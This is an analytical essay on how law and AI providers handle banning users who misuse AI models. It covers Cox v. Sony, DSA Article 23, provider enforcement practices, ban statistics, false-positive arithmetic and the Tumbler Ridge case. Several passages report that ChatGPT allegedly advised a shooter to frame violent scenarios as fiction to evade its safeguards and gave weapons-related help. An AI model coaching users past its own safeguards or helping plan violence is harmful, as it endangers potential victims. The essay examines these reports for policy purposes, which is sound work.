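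In *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, Bercu (2026) objects that the Court did not tell internet providers to ignore infringement. That is true, but Perlmutter was concerned about incentives.

### Europe's direct duty

The European Union made suspending repeat offenders a duty rather than a condition. Article 23 of its Digital Services Act, which has applied generally since February 2024, requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently provide "manifestly illegal" content, meaning content that a layperson could see is illegal without any substantive analysis.

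| | Section 512(i) | Article 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A condition of safe harbor | A duty, with possible fines |
| Services covered | Any service that wants one of the four safe harbors | Online platforms, except most small companies |
| Conduct | Repeat copyright infringement | Frequently providing manifestly illegal content of any kind |
| Warning | None required | Required before suspension |
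| Sanction | Termination in appropriate circumstances | Suspension for a reasonable period |
| User's challenge | No required appeal against termination | An internal complaint system and access to outside dispute settlement |

The platform must judge each case individually, considering how many illegal items the user provided in a given period, what share of the user's total they made up, how serious the items and their consequences were, and, where possible, what the user intended. These factors resemble the unwritten ones that Lange weighed at Motherless. The platform must also explain its policy in its terms, with examples and the length of suspensions.

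Article 23 also applies to people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices. After warning them, a platform must stop processing their notices for a time. That should protect users better than the American system, in which a wrongly accused user may have to sue the sender and prove that the sender knowingly made a misrepresentation.

Article 23 covers only a small part of what AI providers do. It applies to online platforms, which are services that store users' information and, at their request, spread it to the public. A public feed of AI-generated videos or a gallery where users publish their own chatbots would probably qualify, unless it is a minor part of another service. A private conversation with a chatbot would not, because the user isn't publishing anything. Article 23 therefore doesn't cover someone who repeatedly asks a model in private for help with a scam, even if the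 provider detects every attempt.

### What presses AI providers to ban users

Copyright law gives AI providers little reason to ban anyone, and *Cox* left them with even less. The continuing cases are about what companies built. In one, authors accuse NVIDIA of giving customers scripts designed to download a dataset that included pirated books. A court let the claim proceed because the scripts plausibly had no legal use. Closing customers' accounts would not have fixed that problem.

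For more serious harms, the main legal threat is a negligence suit. The injured person must show that the provider owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm through that failure. *Cox* does not control these cases because it was decided under copyright law. But American courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for failing to stop someone else's crime, and they have not settled when an AI provider owes a duty to its users' victims.

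The family of a girl wounded in the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, has sued OpenAI, which had banned the shooter's account months earlier without telling the police. A ban may therefore be only part of what a court considers reasonable care. It can also help the injured person's case by showing that the provider had recognized a danger. In other suits, families say that a chatbot harmed the person using it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI for negligence in 2025. Cases like theirs put pressure on providers to change how a model responds to someone in distress, and banning that person could be the wrong response.

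State attorneys general can also enforce consumer-protection laws that ban unfair or deceptive business practices. Kentucky's attorney general sued the chatbot company Character.AI in January 2026 over alleged harm to children. These laws could apply to a provider that, like Escape, promises to close accounts and never does, but a provider can reduce this risk by promising less.

The best-known Canadian proposals after Tumbler Ridge concern reporting users to the police more than banning them. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national standard for when AI companies must report threats. A legal duty to ban would have added nothing in the Tumbler Ridge case, since OpenAI had already closed the account.

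No law in force in the United States, Canada or the European Union by December 2026 appears to require AI providers in general to ban users for repeated misuse. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest, but only for features that make users' content public. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Bans might be one way to do that, but the Act doesn't require developers to ban repeat offenders. California's law on frontier models covers developers' safety plans and incident reports.

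Concern for reputation can partly substitute for legal pressure. A provider that wants to sell to schools, banks and governments has reason to avoid headlines about a known scammer who kept an account. But this pressure is weaker when the customer is lucrative and only the provider's own staff have seen the misuse, as was the case at Cox.

### Would a conditional safe harbor help?

Congress could offer AI providers a bargain like the one it made in 1998, protecting them from some lawsuits if they detect misuse and remove serious or repeat offenders. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, is a partial precedent. It would have given AI developers limited immunity when professionals use their products, provided the developers published technical documentation, but it would not have required them to ban anyone.

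The best argument for such a safe harbor is that negligence law can penalize a provider for monitoring its users. If a company monitors them and misses one dangerous person among many flagged accounts, its own records may become the main evidence against it. A company that monitors less has fewer records, although a court might still decide that it should have known. A safe harbor could remove this disadvantage for providers that monitor carefully, but it would have to depart from section 512(m), which requires no monitoring.

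*Cox* also shows the weakness of the idea, since immunity is valuable only to a provider that expects to lose lawsuits without it. Nobody yet knows how often AI providers will lose. If they seldom do, they have little reason to accept the conditions. But if they lose often, immunity would deny compensation to people who may have been physically injured, which is a more serious harm than a record label losing royalties.

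A provider could also comply only on paper, counting bans while letting the same people back in, as Cox did with subscribers it terminated. A rule requiring a ban after a set number of strikes would be especially easy to satisfy this way.

The opposite risk is that providers would ban too many people. Suppose a provider thinks that one flagged user in 1,000 will cause harm that leads to a $10 million judgment. The expected cost of keeping each flagged user is $10,000, while a $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. The provider would ban all 1,000, although 999 of them would never have cost it anything. Ordinary liability already creates this pressure, and a safe harbor that rewarded only bans would add to it.

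A broad safe harbor therefore seems premature, and a narrower rule would be easier to defend. It could stop plaintiffs from using a provider's monitoring against it merely because the monitoring missed someone, if the provider kept records of its decisions, reviewed serious cases individually, and heard appeals. A provider that identified a serious threat and ignored it would lose that protection. For repeated but less serious misuse, Article 23 is a better model than section 512(i). It requires a platform to consider gravity and intent and to warn users before suspending them, and a platform can't escape that duty by deciding it doesn't need a safe harbor.

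## How do AI providers sanction accounts for misuse?

Few laws specify how an AI provider should treat a user who misuses its models, so each provider has written its own procedure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have similar ones. Software checks users' activity against the company's usage policy, and staff may review what it flags. The company then chooses a response, from refusing one request to closing the account, and the user can usually appeal.

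### From a flagged request to a ban

Providers detect misuse mostly with automated systems. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers, which are versions of its Claude model prompted or trained to recognize a particular kind of violation. Several can run at once during a conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI also compare uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. Google similarly monitors its Gemini API, through which developers' software sends requests to its models. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, it keeps prompts and answers for 55 days to look for violations.

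A provider may flag a user's activity before it has found a violation. OpenAI runs extra automated checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests. It says in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, says that trained staff review flagged conversations along with the surrounding messages and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. Google says only that its employees "may" assess flagged content.

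The mildest response affects a single request. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the model's answer, and bans people only in "a very limited set of circumstances" for egregious behavior. Blocking an answer leaves the account open, as does a host's removal of one infringing file.

If the user continues, the sanctions get heavier. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings that the company may terminate the account. Its current guidance adds temporary suspensions, and a warning may include a deadline for fixing the problem. Google may first email developers to ask about their use of the Gemini API, then limit their usage, suspend them temporarily and, as a last resort, close their access.

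Providers skip these steps for grave misuse. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company immediately bans accounts that upload or request child sexual abuse material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse. OpenAI also has a "zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to assist violence. If an offense warrants a ban, it may also close the user's other accounts. It notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The Senate committee mentioned this kind of "flagrant" misconduct in 1998, but Congress left it out of section 512(i).

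OpenAI and Google include an appeal link in the notice they send to a banned user. A banned Anthropic user appeals by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form. The user can still delete the account and export data from the same screen, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. YouTube's rule is harsher, because the owner of a terminated channel loses every video.

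### Warnings, reasons and strike counts

None of the three companies' enforcement pages gives a number of strikes that leads to a ban.

| Service | Strike count | Warning before a ban | Reasons for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None published | Anthropic sends warnings but doesn't promise one before every ban | Its appeals page lists general grounds and doesn't promise an individual explanation |
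| OpenAI | None published | For some violations | OpenAI says that a closure notice contains the reason |
| Google's consumer AI products | None published; "repeated violations" may lead to restrictions | Google notifies users of confirmed violations | Google doesn't say how much detail the notice includes |
| Google's Gemini API | None published | Google may contact the developer first | Google promises an appeal link but doesn't mention reasons |

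OpenAI is not quite consistent about whether it gives sanctioned users a reason. On its help page, it tells users to look for the reason in the notice, but on its content moderation page it says only that it "may" notify them with details and reasons.

Google warns in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account. For many people, that would be much worse than losing a chatbot, because the same account holds their email and photos.

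A provider could keep its thresholds secret so that misusers can't stop one violation short of them. It could also argue that no single number would suit both a crude insult and a request for help with a weapon, but this reason is weaker, because the provider could publish a count for minor violations and still ban people at once for grave ones. Software that tracks violations and sends warnings presumably uses some threshold already. A user who has received two warnings and doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether a third would end the account. The U.S. Copyright Office objected to the same kind of uncertainty in repeat-infringer policies.

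### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every half year. The table adds three rates calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned bans as a share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
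| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

None of these rates measures how often Anthropic bans someone by mistake. In the latest period, users appealed about 3.5 percent of bans, but many who didn't appeal may have had reasons other than guilt. An innocent user might find it easier to switch to another company's model. A scammer with 500 fake accounts might not bother to appeal, or might appeal every ban.

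The 10.6 percent success rate for appeals is also a poor estimate of how often bans are mistaken, for different reasons. Anthropic reviews its own decisions, so it may have wrongly rejected some appeals and granted others out of leniency to people who did break a rule. People who appeal are also probably innocent more often than people who don't. If every overturned ban was a mistake and there were no others, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes in six months. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, it made about 1.2 million. A better estimate would require re-examining a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed.

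Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, so it seems unlikely that a person reviewed each ban beforehand. At five minutes per account, that would have taken more than 650 people working eight hours every day.

### Why did the number of bans jump?

Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no reason for the increase.

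Anthropic may have counted more kinds of violations. Its reports for July to December 2024 and January to June 2025 mentioned only violations of its usage policy. In January 2026, Anthropic added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and of its Supported Region Policy, which governs where people may use Claude. The totals may therefore include people whose only violation was opening an account from an unsupported country. But the new wording first appeared beside the figure of 1.45 million, so it can't by itself explain a jump in the following six months. Anthropic may also have started enforcing the regional rules more strictly, though it hasn't said so.

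The campaigns Anthropic has publicized are much too small to explain the increase. Miller (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models*, reports that Anthropic linked more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies trying to extract Claude's capabilities. That would be about 0.2 percent of the bans. Anthropic made even fewer reports of child sexual exploitation in the period, 15,079.

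Anthropic expanded its enforcement in 2026, but too late to affect these figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), an article about the company's filing to sell shares to the public, dates the expansion to August and September.

More users, or a wave of automatically created accounts, could also have raised the total number of bans. Such a wave would probably have lowered the share of bans that users appealed, since nobody depends on any one of those accounts. That share hardly changed, which is weak evidence that many of the additional bans affected real people. The higher success rate of appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more carefully.

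### Figures from other providers

OpenAI and Google don't appear to publish comparable worldwide totals. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 794 government requests for user data, but not the number of bans or appeals. In *Public Data. Public Sources*, the campaign site No AI Lockout compares how companies restrict accounts and also finds no OpenAI table like Anthropic's. Google's enforcement pages contain no totals either.

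OpenAI publishes data under the EU's Digital Services Act, but the figures cover only some of its services and only users in the EU. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions of service, and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. Some users counted in the suspension figures may therefore have received only a warning and kept their access.

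### One account, many people

An AI account often serves more people than the one who opened it. A company may buy Claude for its whole staff. A developer may build a homework app that sends every student's questions to OpenAI through one API key, a code that identifies the paying customer. The provider can read the questions but may not know which student asked them. Banning the developer would cut off all the students, much as disconnecting a household's internet also punishes members who shared nothing illegally.

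The risk grows quickly as an organization gains users. Suppose one user in 10,000 seriously misuses a model in a given month. An app with 5,000 users then has a 39 percent chance of at least one misuser that month, and an app with 50,000 users has a 99 percent chance. If one person's conduct were enough for a ban, almost no large developer could keep its account.

OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that developers attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a code that stays the same for each end user but doesn't reveal the person's name. OpenAI says in its *Safety best practices* that identifiers make it less likely that one user's misuse will disrupt access for the rest.

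OpenAI's developer guide to GPT-5, a model released in 2025, describes sanctions that can be narrower if an organization uses identifiers for its end users. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and an organization whose requests repeatedly reach a high level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organization loses access to the model. If the organization uses identifiers, OpenAI can instead block a single end user when it is highly confident of a violation. Similarly, OpenAI may respond to suspicious cybersecurity requests by temporarily revoking access for the affected user if the organization uses identifiers, or for the entire organization if it doesn't.

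When an app's user tries to create child sexual abuse material, OpenAI also gives the developer a chance to ban that user first. OpenAI bans the developer if a pattern of abuse continues.

Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across their whole account. Google may ask its cloud customers about flagged prompts, and may suspend those who fail to address the behavior or whose abuse is severe or recurring. Vercel runs a gateway that connects developers to many companies' models. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026), the gateway can pass identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta so that a provider can act against one user.

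OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual end user's identifier, so a student it blocked by mistake would have to ask the developer for help. The developer might be able to assign the student a new identifier, but a careless developer could do the same for someone who deserved the block.

Providers still need the power to ban whole organizations. Without it, a fraud ring could register as a company and replace each blocked user with another. The threat of a ban also gives developers a reason to control their own users, whom they know better than the provider does. But this works only if developers hear about the problem and have time to fix it, as under OpenAI's seven-day rule.

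### Reported bans of whole organizations

Some customers say they received no such warning. The most detailed account is alpinisme's April 2026 post, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. alpinisme worked for an agricultural technology company where about 70 people woke up to emails saying Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts. Anthropic invited each person to appeal individually, so alpinisme first assumed the ban was personal and searched recent conversations for a cause. The staff wondered whether questions about fertilizer or GPS satellites had triggered it.

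The company's separate API account kept working, and Anthropic sent a renewal bill for it the day after the suspension. But the administrators could no longer see its usage or billing because the ban covered their email addresses. A day and a half after the suspension, the company had heard nothing from Anthropic. The post mentions a similar complaint on Twitter that an Anthropic employee had replied to.

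Anthropic's appeals page describes a procedure for this situation. When Anthropic pauses an organization because of "unusual activity," its users in good standing see a notice after logging in and can request a review. Such a notice would at least have saved the author from searching for something they had personally done wrong.

Developers have made similar complaints about OpenAI. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a software developer in Kazakhstan wrote that OpenAI closed their organization's account on March 30, 2026, without naming the policy at issue. OpenAI rejected the appeal in less than 24 hours and said it would consider no others. In *Account Deactivated in Error*, a developer in the United Kingdom suspected that the ban was due to where an app's users lived, which the developer could not fully control. The developer had paid $200 for a ChatGPT subscription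 that month.

A suspension can affect an app's users as well as its developer. In *Production Outage (5,000+ Users Impacted)*, sanjay_kinta (2026) wrote that an automated suspension by Google had shut down a financial app. The case concerned the security of an API key rather than misuse. A Google support engineer had opened a case, and the developer had appealed.

All four accounts come from customers, who may not know or admit what happened, and providers have privacy and security reasons not to discuss individual cases in public. We can't tell from the posts how common mistaken bans are, but they show why a customer needs to know the alleged violation. A developer who doesn't know whether the problem was a prompt, a leaked key or a user's location can't fix it or write a useful appeal.

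### What copyright lawsuits revealed

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, whereas much of the best evidence about copyright enforcement came from lawsuits. That evidence covered matters that Anthropic's totals leave out.

A count of terminations doesn't show the reason for each one. Cox's records showed that most of the subscribers it terminated in its last years of enforcement before the lawsuit had paid late or used too much bandwidth. Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans doesn't show how many people tried to build a weapon, how many ran scams and how many lived in an unsupported country.

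The lawsuits also showed what happened after a sanction, such as Cox reactivating accounts and the repeat uploads at Grooveshark. AI providers could report how many users break the rules again after a warning and how many bans they later reverse without an appeal. They could do this without identifying anyone or revealing how they detect misuse.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) details operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks to biological misuse. Anthropic describes these as the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. The company acted in all of them, whereas the Cox emails showed managers deciding not to act.

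In a filing required by securities law, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules had supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it limited or ended their access. The company said that finding violations takes time, and that it expected the share to shrink as enforcement improved. The Cox lawsuit revealed that Cox had kept some customers partly for the revenue they brought in. Anthropic's estimate shows that it has a substantial financial reason to act slowly, but not that it delayed any ban for money. To learn whether that reason affected its decisions, outsiders would need to know when staff first identified each violation and how long the account stayed open afterward.

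## How much evidence should an AI account ban require?

An online service that receives a copyright infringement notice must decide whether to believe an outsider's accusation. An AI provider usually has the conversation, so it can see what the user typed, but it must work out why they typed it.

Services that enforce copyright rules rarely have to determine a user's purpose. Someone who copies a song without permission infringes even if they think the copying is legal, as the Second Circuit held in *MP3tunes*. But when people use AI, their purpose is often the only difference between a violation and ordinary work.

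### What a conversation can show

A security tester hired to find weaknesses in a company's systems may ask a model for working attack code, but a criminal may ask for the same code and claim it is for a test. The provider could request proof that the system's owner agreed to the test, but many people who find and report bugs in good faith have no contract to show.

Medical questions can be just as ambiguous. Someone who asks how much of a painkiller is fatal may be a nurse, a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets, a person considering suicide, or a poisoner. A provider should want to ban only the poisoner. Banning the suicidal person could end a conversation that might have led them to help.

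Claims of fiction are hard to judge because many people write about violence in fiction, and the excuse is easy to make. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes a magazine's allegation that ChatGPT advised the shooter to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards. A provider that accepted every such claim would let dangerous users keep their accounts, but rejecting every claim would mean banning crime writers. A detail that the story doesn't need, such as the timetable of a real school, would be more useful evidence.

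The rest of the conversation often helps reviewers judge a user's intent. Mother Jones (2026) recounts that the alleged gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun three minutes before he began firing. Any new gun owner might ask that, but he had also written about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when the student union would be busiest. OpenAI has its reviewers read beyond the flagged message because automated systems may miss intent.

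A provider can't always do this. OpenAI has sold business plans covering more than nine million users, and the terms of such plans largely prevent the provider from seeing customers' conversations. An industry source told Mother Jones that violent talk on these accounts was often "a total blind spot."

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false positives when misuse is rare. Suppose 10,000 of a provider's 100 million accounts misuse its model, and a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others.

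It will flag 9,000 misusers. But 0.1 percent of the other 99,990,000 accounts is 99,990, so the detector flags about 11 innocent users for every guilty one. The share of flagged accounts that are guilty is:

9,000 / (9,000 + 99,990) = 8.3%

The provider might therefore wait for a second flag. If the two flags are independent, the chance of catching a misuser both times is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, and the chance of flagging an innocent user twice is one in a million. The provider would ban 8,100 misusers and about 100 innocent users, so about 99 percent of the bans would be correct. But it would miss 1,900 misusers, compared with 1,000 under the one-flag rule.

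| Rule | Misusers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8.3% |
| Two independent flags | 8,100 | About 100 | 98.8% |
| Two flags, if 20% of wrongly flagged users get a second wrong flag | 8,100 | About 20,000 | 28.8% |

These rates are illustrative, but the scale is realistic. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. At the same false-positive rate, a detector would flag about 900,000 innocent people.

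### Why two flags may amount to one

The 99 percent figure depends on the flags being independent, but wrong flags tend to repeat, as mistaken copyright notices do. A novelist writing about a massacre will return to it the next day, and a detector that wrongly flagged the first chapter will probably flag the second. If one in five wrongly flagged users gets another wrong flag, more than 70 percent of the twice-flagged accounts belong to innocent people, as the last row of the table shows.

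Owen and Hayes report in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations several times in June 2025. The flags rightly drew attention to her, but a writer working on a similar scene for several days might have triggered just as many.

The detector's misses also tend to repeat, because a criminal who finds wording that fools it will keep using that wording. Many of the 1,000 misusers it missed would therefore stay hidden however long the provider waited.

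A second piece of evidence is more valuable if it comes from a different source. For example, a person could read the whole conversation, or an investigator could check whether the account shares payment details with a known fraud ring. Running the same conversation through a similar classifier adds much less.

### Checking again without waiting for another violation

A provider can't wait for a second violation before banning an account when the first could be catastrophic, as with a biological weapon. Instead, it needs to recheck the evidence it already has.

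Suppose that wrongly banning someone does an amount of harm C, and that banning a real misuser prevents an amount of harm H. If p is the probability that the user is guilty, a ban does more good than harm on average when:

p > C / (C + H)

At 8.3 percent, the ban is worthwhile only if H is at least 11 times C. That is unlikely for a user who seems to be writing spam, but easily true for one who seems to be making a pathogen.

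Taken literally, this formula would allow a provider to ban almost every biology student, because H could be so large that even a tiny suspicion would justify a ban. The formula also counts only the harm that a ban would prevent, which is small if the user can get the same help elsewhere. A better first step is to pause the account while someone reviews it. A pause of a few hours harms an innocent user much less than a ban, so weaker evidence can justify it.

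Review would reduce wrongful bans but not eliminate them. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 percent of the flagged misusers and mistakenly confirm 2 percent of the flagged innocent users. They would ban 8,100 misusers and 2,000 innocent people, so about one ban in five would be wrong. At five minutes per account, reviewing all 108,990 accounts would take about 9,000 hours. A provider could more easily spend that time on the gravest suspicions than on every possible violation.

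### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that an automated system flagged the messages and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

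OpenAI banned the account for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities," according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. The company required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others before referring a user to the police, and it concluded that this case did not meet that threshold. It said it also weighed users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family.

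The police had information that OpenAI apparently lacked. They had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once removed guns, later returning them. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* adds that officers had detained Van Rootselaar under the Mental Health Act more than once.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed an educational assistant, five students and herself. About 25 other people were injured.

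OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police two days later. After the police released the shooter's name, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for finding banned users who return had missed.

### The letter of February 26

OpenAI met Canadian ministers on February 24. Two days later, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister to explain the decision and promise changes. OpenAI would set up a direct contact for Canadian police, keep improving its referral criteria, connect distressed users with local support, and get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts.

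O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. The company no longer required a user to mention the target, weapon or date, because someone planning violence might never do so. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account it banned in June.

At least some of these changes came before the shooting, since O'Leary said OpenAI had made them over the previous several months. But she didn't mention any review of accounts banned under the older, stricter test. A provider that changes its criteria should reopen the cases it found hardest, and a case that had divided a dozen employees would have been an obvious candidate.

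Requiring a threat to be "imminent" was part of the problem, because it excludes people who are dangerous but not yet ready to act. The attack came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right that nothing was imminent in June 2025. The new criteria still refer to "potential risk of imminent violence," and O'Leary didn't explain how they would cover an attack that far in the future.

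Hindsight also makes it easy to judge the decision too harshly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts its staff reviewed that month, or how many of those users never hurt anyone. Mother Jones says it is hard to know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, since the police had already received so many warnings. But the police could have compared the messages with their own records, which OpenAI could not do.

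### What came out later

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient," according to DW. Families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors later filed 30 more, according to a news report republished by Edelson, a law firm.

British Columbia sued OpenAI on September 21 in federal court in San Francisco. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province accuses the company of deactivating the account without permanently blocking the user, and wants a court to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province based some of its allegations on press reports and whistleblowers.

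That same week, Mother Jones published what it said were the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, including the chatbot's vivid account of how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described another media report alleging that ChatGPT had helped the shooter assemble and use 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack.

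An official investigation could show whether these descriptions are accurate, but it has stalled. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for information about the shooter's interactions with its products. According to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, a 2026 Canadian Press report, the company did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order.

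If the reported conversations are genuine, they show a conflict of interest that copyright services seldom had. The infringement notices Cox received described what its subscribers had done, but a chat log also includes the responses of the provider's own product. A company that reports a dangerous user may therefore be giving the police evidence against itself.

### Proof for a warning, a ban and a referral

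In June 2025, OpenAI was sure enough to ban the account but not to call the police. That difference can make sense, because a ban requires proof that the user broke a rule, while calling the police requires a prediction that someone may get hurt. A provider can be certain that a user broke a rule and still have little idea how dangerous the user is.

| Response | What the provider should establish | How good the evidence should be | What a mistake costs |
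|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The user may have broken a rule | One credible flag | Irritation, and perhaps a lawful question that the user no longer dares to ask |
| Short pause | The conversation may involve grave harm | One credible flag, followed by prompt human review | Some lost work |
| Ban | The user broke a serious rule, or kept breaking lesser ones | A reviewer who has read the context thinks it very likely | The account and possibly the work stored in it |
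| Referral | The user may seriously injure someone | Specific signs of danger, even without a complete plan | A police visit, a lasting record, or a dangerous confrontation |

A referral therefore needn't always require more certainty than a ban. If a provider thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a user will attack a school, it has a strong reason to ask someone with more information, even though it has little proof of a plan. A ban alone rarely addresses that concern. One Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that OpenAI's ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by leaving the person to "go use some alternative chatbot."

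### The privacy objection to more referrals

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and those who fear being reported to the police for a dark thought may stop asking for help. In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, for privacy reasons. But suicidal feelings are common among mass shooters, so a provider can't always tell a danger to the user from a danger to others.

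Michael German, a former FBI agent who campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that police sometimes respond badly to the reports.

The arithmetic supports German. People who are planning an attack are much rarer than people who break some rule. Suppose there are 100 planners among 100 million accounts. The detector described earlier would flag 90 of them along with about 100,000 other people, or about one planner in every 1,100 flags. Reviewers with the same error rates as before would confirm 81 planners and 2,000 others, so the provider would report about 25 harmless people for each planner.

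Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens next. Checking a name against existing police records is a modest intrusion, and in Tumbler Ridge it would have turned up the mental-health calls and the guns. Sending armed officers to the home of someone in a mental-health crisis is much riskier. Some places have threat assessment teams, which combine mental-health and police expertise and gather information before deciding how to intervene. A provider could require less evidence to report someone to such a team than to make an emergency call.

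Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026, without breaking them down. That is about one for every 4.5 million weekly users, based on the February user figure. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline, so it is unclear how much its practice changed after Tumbler Ridge.

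OpenAI makes far more child-safety reports, with more than 126,000 in the first half of the year. This is partly because an image of child abuse is illegal whatever the user intended, while someone usually has to guess what the user behind a violent message will do. The police also depend on providers to find these messages, since outsiders can't see them as they can a public post. Government agencies sent OpenAI only 28 emergency requests for data in those six months.

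Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. The most useful figures would be how many referrals the police considered credible and how many led to a visit, an arrest or nothing.

Other providers disclose less about their criteria. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases in six weeks in which Anthropic reported a user's conversations to the police, one involving an alleged threat against its chief executive. According to Brinsa, Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports.

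### Would fairer procedures work?

Most proposals for making bans fairer are modeled on court procedures. The provider would need stronger evidence for heavier penalties, and it would have to give its reasons, have a person review the decision, and let someone independent hear the appeal.

Providers already use tiered penalties to some extent. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) reports that OpenAI may warn or temporarily suspend people who seek child sexual abuse material, and may permanently remove those who continue. This appears milder than the immediate ban OpenAI described in 2025. A warning could interrupt someone early and point them toward treatment, but it also lets a potentially dangerous person keep their account.

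If a provider requires less proof for more severe misuse, people accused of the worst conduct could end up with the least protection. Criminal courts do the reverse and require the most proof when a conviction would do the most damage. A provider can avoid this problem by lowering the standard only for temporary suspensions. Before it makes a ban permanent, it should be as sure about a suspected weapon-maker as about a suspected scammer.

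Human review is worth having, but people can read the same messages and disagree, as the dozen employees at OpenAI did. A reviewer who sees the software's verdict first may also defer to it, especially late in a long shift. Providers could test for this by mixing accounts known to be innocent into the queue and counting how many the reviewers ban.

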